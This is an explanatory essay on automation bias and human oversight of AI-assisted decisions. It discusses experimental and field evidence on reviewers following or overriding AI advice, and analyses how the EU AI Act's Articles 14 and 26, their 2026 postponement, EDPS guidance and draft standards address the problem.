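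Some professionals decided alone. Others received recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" one that used both and favoured men and Germans. Most would have earned more by always following either AI. But when the AI's recommendation clearly favoured one applicant, the professionals chose that person only about 55 percent of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that this was algorithm aversion, not automation bias.

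But the generic AI still influenced the professionals. Those who decided alone slightly favoured women, while those with the generic AI discriminated against women and Italians, and followed its recommendations as readily as others followed the fair AI's. So reviewers can ignore a system so often that they don't benefit from its accuracy, yet still adopt some of its discrimination.

The screen showed how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade, so the system was not very opaque, and opacity cannot explain why participants followed it. They did so despite the researchers' warning that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate. In follow-up interviews, participants said they were unwilling to challenge their employer's guidelines and wanted more guidance on when to override an AI. Making the software easier to understand would not solve either problem.

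The used-car experiment also shows that the same group can make both mistakes. Participants overrode about 39 percent of the AI's wrong assessments and about 28 percent of its correct ones. They were only slightly better than chance at telling the two apart, so encouraging them to override more often would mostly have produced new errors.

### Overrides in deployed systems

Outside the laboratory, researchers often know how frequently staff override a system but not how often it was wrong. One example is the automated system that, according to GISWatch, Polish job centres used between 2014 and 2019 to decide what help unemployed people could apply for. Staff interviewed each person at a computer, and the system scored the answers and assigned a profile. According to HIIG, a Berlin institute for research on the internet and society, the three profiles covered 2, 65 and 33 percent of the unemployed,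 and the rules made it difficult to change someone's category.

A clerk in such a system may rarely change a profile for at least three reasons: the profiles are usually right, the clerk accepts them without thinking, or the clerk sees that one is wrong but has no practical way to change it. Only thoughtless acceptance is automation bias. When the rules prevent a change, the problem is the limited control at the bottom of Strauß's diagram. To tell the three apart, someone would have to reassess a sample of cases without seeing the assigned profiles, and ask the clerks which changes they had wanted to make.

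Frequent overrides don't prove that oversight works either, as the used-car experiment showed. An employer needs to know how many wrong outputs reviewers reject and how many correct ones they reject.

Some evidence from practice is more encouraging. The researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine mention child welfare experts who corrected wrong advice from an algorithm and people who intervened when their autonomous car was getting into danger. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial with real patients in which doctors' notes looked much the same whether or not a chatbot had assisted, and treats this as evidence that doctors did not simply adopt the chatbot's content. But the comparison did not separate out the cases where the chatbot was wrong, so it cannot show how many errors the doctors would have caught.

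Laboratory and field evidence both show that having a human in the loop does not guarantee that anyone will correct an error. In some cases of each kind people did correct errors, so Strauß's objection does not apply equally everywhere. The experiments provide better evidence of how advice misleads people, while the Polish case shows how an organisation's rules can make a reviewer's judgement irrelevant.

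None of these studies tests the most distinctive part of Strauß's theory. To test it, researchers would have to give reviewers the same advice from a program they can inspect and from a neural network they cannot, while keeping the answers equally easy to check. They would also have to test a system that changes while people use it. The experiments also don't show what happens when errors are rare. The pathology trial came closest to testing this, with errors in about 2 percent of observations, and harm was rare. But its pathologists were judging individual diagnoses, and the result may not hold for output that is harder to check.

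## The EU AI Act's oversight duty and replies to the objection

Strauß published *Deep Automation Bias* on 20 April 2021, one day before the European Commission proposed the AI Act, so the paper does not discuss it. His objection, applied to the Act, is that a person legally required to oversee an AI system may not notice its errors or may be unable to act on them. The Commission anticipated part of this problem. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Commission's first draft already named automation bias in the article on human oversight.

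### What Articles 14 and 26 require

The oversight duties cover high-risk systems. These include AI for sensitive uses listed in an annex, such as hiring, education and asylum, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. Article 14 addresses the provider, which develops a system and places it on the market, and Article 26 addresses the deployer, which uses it. If an employer buys software that scores job applicants, the vendor is the provider and the employer is the deployer.

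*Article 14* (European Commission) requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Providers can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The article also lists what they must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". *Article 26* (European Commission) sets out what deployers must add. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties but left the wording of both articles unchanged. Most of the articles' provisions correspond to a factor in Strauß's two-circle model of system behaviour and user practice.

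| Provision | Factor in Strauß's model | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies: 14(4)(a) | Transparency, user skills | How much understanding is enough when the model is opaque |
| Remain aware of automation bias: 14(4)(b) | Awareness of a possible problem | Whether awareness leads to better decisions |
| Interpret the output correctly: 14(4)(c) | Usability, transparency | Whether the explanations help people catch errors |
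| Disregard, override or reverse the output, and stop the system: 14(4)(d) and (e) | Controllability | Whether the employer tolerates overrides |
| Competence, training, authority and support for overseers: 26(2) | Skills, experience, resources | Review time and workload |

The Act deals best with controllability. A high-risk system with no working override, like the autopilot Strauß imagined, could not meet Article 14. (Real aircraft come under separate aviation rules, which only have to take the Act's requirements into account.)

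The Act is weakest on the reviewer's resources. Deployers must provide the "necessary support", but the Act sets no minimum review time or maximum workload, and Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. An employer could ask a trained recruiter with full authority to check 400 scores in an eight-hour day, or one every 72 seconds. An inspector could object that this is not the necessary support, but neither article gives a number to back up the objection.

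Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how management pressure can undermine human oversight. Between 2016 and 2019, an automated system compared the income that welfare recipients had reported with tax records, and discrepancies often led to debt notices. Staff had most of what Article 14 requires, since, according to the EDPS, they had the theoretical power and understanding to override the system. But management set targets for the number of notices, and many employees processed them without a proper review.

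A warning about automation bias would probably not help overseers who make errors because their workload is unreasonable. According to *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, such errors can fall outside the concept. The remedy would be fewer cases or more staff, which only the deployer can provide.

Article 26 does help employees in one way, by requiring employers to inform workers' representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace. A works council of the kind Strauß wants to involve would then at least know that there is a system to examine, and could ask how many cases each reviewer will have to handle.

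### Why awareness is hard to enforce

Automation bias is the only psychological bias that the Act names, and Laux and Ruschemeier know of no earlier EU rule that explicitly mentions a cognitive bias. They found little in the legislative history to explain the choice. In an opinion, the European Parliament warned that a human in the loop is not always a feasible corrective, and called for safety by design as well as trained overseers. The warning comes close to Strauß's view, but the final recitals, which explain the Act's purpose, no longer contain it.

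Naming only this bias could also lead providers to design systems that encourage people to reject output too often, which would harm deployers and applicants. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that legislators may have accepted this risk because they cared more about keeping humans in control of decisions. That preference is defensible, but it has a drawback, since professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment often ignored advice that would have earned them more.

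The Act also makes the provider responsible for enabling awareness of automation bias, although the bias occurs at the deployer's workplace. The provider controls the interface and instructions, but the deployer controls workload, training and the working environment, all of which affect how carefully people check. Article 26, which sets out deployers' duties, does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue for reading it together with Article 14, so that deployers must also enable awareness as far as they control the causes of the bias. This is plausible, since an overseer who knows nothing about the bias hardly has the necessary competence. But a deployer could reply that legislators named the bias in Article 14 and left it out of Article 26.

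Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a vendor does not comply with Article 14 just by adding a paragraph about automation bias to the manual. They point out that the article requires *effective* oversight, so someone has to assess whether the measure worked. The hiring experiment supports them, since its warning led people to check more but not to choose significantly better applicants.

Proving a violation would be difficult even on Laux and Ruschemeier's reading, because awareness is a state of mind. A recruiter who accepts a wrong score may know all about automation bias but have had no time to check, or may never have heard of it but have checked carefully and made an honest mistake. A single decision rarely shows which. An authority could recreate the review as an experiment with many cases, but they expect this to be too slow and expensive. They consider expert testimony more practical.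 A psychologist could examine what the employer told its reviewers and the time stamps of their decisions. Approving the score for a half-hour interview after ten seconds would be good evidence that the reviewer didn't check it, though a slow approval would prove little.

It is also often unclear which decision would have been right. Laux and Ruschemeier take an example from Langer and colleagues in which a vendor treats hiring software as fair if it selects women at a rate at least 80 percent of the rate for men. From ten women and ten men, the software selects three women and four men. The women's rate is 75 percent of the men's, which is below the threshold, but selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal. A reviewer might reasonably see no unfairness in such small numbers, and EU discrimination law has relied more on context than on such ratios. Nobody can show that the reviewer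 was wrong to accept the shortlist without establishing that it was unfair.

Some systems are exempt from the duty. A provider can decide, with no prior check by an authority, that a system for a listed use is not high-risk, for example because it is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people may rely too much on a system even when it is only supposed to support them. The exception therefore depends on reviewers remaining independent of the software, and Strauß doubts that they will.

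### Two reviewers for biometric identification

Article 14(5) has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces in a crowd with a watch list. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

As in Strauß's own review model, a second reviewer helps only to the extent that the two reviewers make different mistakes. Suppose the software produces 1,000 false matches and each reviewer would confirm half of them. The first reviewer lets 500 through. If the two reviewers' mistakes are independent, the second confirms half of those 500, and 250 false matches pass both reviews. If both reviewers defer to the software, the second will confirm nearly everything the first confirmed. With a 95 percent chance of confirming each of the 500, the second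 reviewer lets 475 pass and catches only 25.

A second reviewer also blocks some correct matches. If each reviewer independently rejects 10 percent of them, the two together block 19 percent. That may be worth accepting for a decision that could lead to an arrest, but only if the second reviewer catches a substantial number of errors.

The word "separately" suggests that the second person must do more than countersign the first person's decision. The EDPS describes a parallel arrangement in which two operators judge a case without knowing each other's decisions. This prevents the reviewers from influencing each other, but the software can still influence both. A deployer could reduce that influence by mixing the software's matches with pairs of photographs the software had rejected, without telling reviewers which were which. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German standards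 body's edition of a draft European standard on human oversight, includes a section on keeping these reviewers independent.

The rule has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where it does not apply if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. In these areas, a false match can lead to someone losing their liberty or a place of safety. When police identify people from recorded material, Article 26 still provides a weaker protection by barring them from taking a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the system's output. A single reviewer who trusts the software might be enough to satisfy this requirement. Article 14 does not require a second reviewer for hiring or other high-risk uses.

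### Replies to the objection

One reply is that oversight is worth having even if reviewers miss many errors, because it gives someone the authority to stop a harmful system and makes clear who must answer for its use. Under Article 26, a deployer must suspend a system without undue delay if it has reason to think that normal use may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights. This could work well for problems that become visible over time, for example through a series of complaints from rejected applicants.

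However, a stop button only helps once somebody notices a problem, and the duty may blame the wrong person. The EDPS warns against using operators as scapegoats. When a controller misses a critical alert, the EDPS wants investigators to ask why the system produced more alerts than anyone could manage. By the same reasoning, if the recruiter who reviews 400 scores a day approves a wrong one, the employer who set the workload should answer for it.

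Others would place requirements on the institution before it uses a system. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argued that a public agency should have to justify using an algorithm and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review and approve the plan. In an earlier proposal that the EDPS summarises, Johann Laux similarly wanted organisations to justify each deployment and publish the results of their oversight tests. He also wanted supervisors to rotate so that they don't become too close to the organisation they supervise.

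This is the best reply to Strauß because it treats the reviewer's reliability as something to measure. The EDPS describes airport security software that inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable intervals and tells screeners whether they caught them. An employer could similarly plant 20 wrong scores among a recruiter's normal cases. If the recruiter approved 12 of them, the over-reliance rate would be 60 percent. The employer would know the right answers, which solves the problem of proof for these cases. It would have to correct the planted scores before they affected anyone.

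The method tests only for errors that someone has thought of. A company that had never suspected its software of favouring bookshelves would not plant that error. The method also works less well for questions of fairness, where people disagree about the right answer. Green's proposal concerns government, so a private employer would need some other body to examine its evidence.

Designers can also make it harder to accept output without thinking. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* proposes two tools for this. A "reflection machine" asks the user questions, such as why the system made its recommendation or what else could explain the evidence. A "defeater" alerts the user to a possible flaw. If a medical system suggests one condition, a defeater might display laboratory values that point to another.

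Both tools need time, so they do little for people who must decide within seconds. The paper also concedes that users may come to treat the questions as a formality, and that too many alerts can overload them. With defeaters, a program that can find the contradictory laboratory values could often pass them to the diagnostic system as well, which would then make fewer such mistakes. The doctor would get no alert for the remaining errors, because neither program would detect them. The paper argues for the tools philosophically and reports no experiment of its own, so how many errors they would prevent remains to be tested.

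In September 2025 the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) issued guidance that offers a different kind of reply and fills several of the gaps in Article 14. The EDPS asks organisations to allow enough time for review and to protect operators who override a system from reprisals. Where operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations, it asks the deployer to treat the system as if it were acting autonomously. But the EDPS expressly says the guidance does not interpret the law, and an employer does not violate the AI Act merely by ignoring it.

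The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has more force. Its Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In a case about credit scores from the German company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice considered whether the score was decisive, even if a person formally had the power to decide otherwise. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a company could comply with Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act and still be making an automated decision under the GDPR. The court's test is closer to Strauß's concern than a duty to appoint an overseer, because it considers how much the machine actually influences the decision. But here too, outsiders can hardly prove whether a person truly made the decision. Article 22 also allows automated decisions with the affected person's consent, under a law that provides safeguards, or when they are necessary for a contract.

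In some tasks, a computer can do the checking. If an AI system draws up a hospital's staff roster, a simple program can confirm that every nurse gets the legal rest period and every ward has enough staff. The system's opacity does not matter for these requirements, and the checking program is not subject to fatigue or automation bias. But somebody must first state the requirements precisely and completely. A program can verify that hiring software meets the 80 percent threshold, but not that the threshold captures what discrimination law requires or that a rejected applicant was unsuitable. People would still have to judge those questions, which are often the ones that matter most to the applicant.

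### Delays, literacy and standards

None of the duties in Articles 14 and 26 applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The Omnibus moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council said they moved the dates because standards and guidance were late and national authorities were being set up slowly.

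Many systems will stay outside the rules for longer. If a provider lawfully places a system on the market before the relevant date, the Act will apply to it, and to later copies of the same model, only after a significant change in design. An employer could therefore buy an opaque hiring program in 2029 with no oversight duty under the Act, if the vendor first sold it before December 2027 and has not significantly changed its design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

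The Omnibus also allows the Commission to limit Article 14 and other articles for certain regulated products if the law on those products protects people at least as well. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where this applies.

Article 4, on AI literacy, already applies to AI systems of every risk level. It originally required providers and deployers to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. Since July 2026, they only have to take measures to help staff develop it, and need not "guarantee any specific level" in any individual. Legislators wanted to reduce the burden, particularly on smaller companies. The Commission must publish practical examples, and a board of representatives of the member states must recommend common objectives.

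This change moves the law further from Strauß's critical AI literacy, which includes being able to decide against using AI. A company could offer staff a short course on writing better prompts and argue that it had complied. The change matters most for the everyday office tools that worried Strauß in his 2024 report, because they are usually not high-risk, so Article 26 does not cover them. Article 26 will still require competent and trained overseers for high-risk systems.

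Much now depends on harmonised standards. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, these translate the Act's requirements into technical specifications and help providers demonstrate compliance. Digital Policy Alert reports that a standard on quality management took effect on 14 October 2026. DIN published a draft of the standard on human oversight in August, with a public consultation until 7 October.

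The draft has separate sections on awareness of automation bias, testing for it, reaction time and overload. If the final version requires realistic tests, it could supply much of what Article 14 lacks. Laux and Ruschemeier had proposed that standards refer to current research on how people work with AI, including research on biases other than automation bias. They considered testing each oversight arrangement a possible "gold standard", but doubted that legislators or standards bodies would want to impose the cost.

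Two things could weaken the standard. First, StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* page describes it as intended primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. A vendor may test its software on rested volunteers with plenty of time, and the results would be a poor guide to how a recruiter with 72 seconds performs. Second, CEN and CENELEC (2025), the European standards organisations, decided to speed up work on AI standards by skipping the final vote when the consultation on a draft has a positive outcome. Comments from the consultation then have to wait for the next version, so if the oversight standard takes this route, its first edition could lack the corrections that critics asked for.

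The Commission must also write guidelines on applying the high-risk requirements, and the Omnibus added Article 26 to the provisions the guidelines must cover. The guidelines would be an obvious place to explain that "necessary support" includes enough time to check each case.
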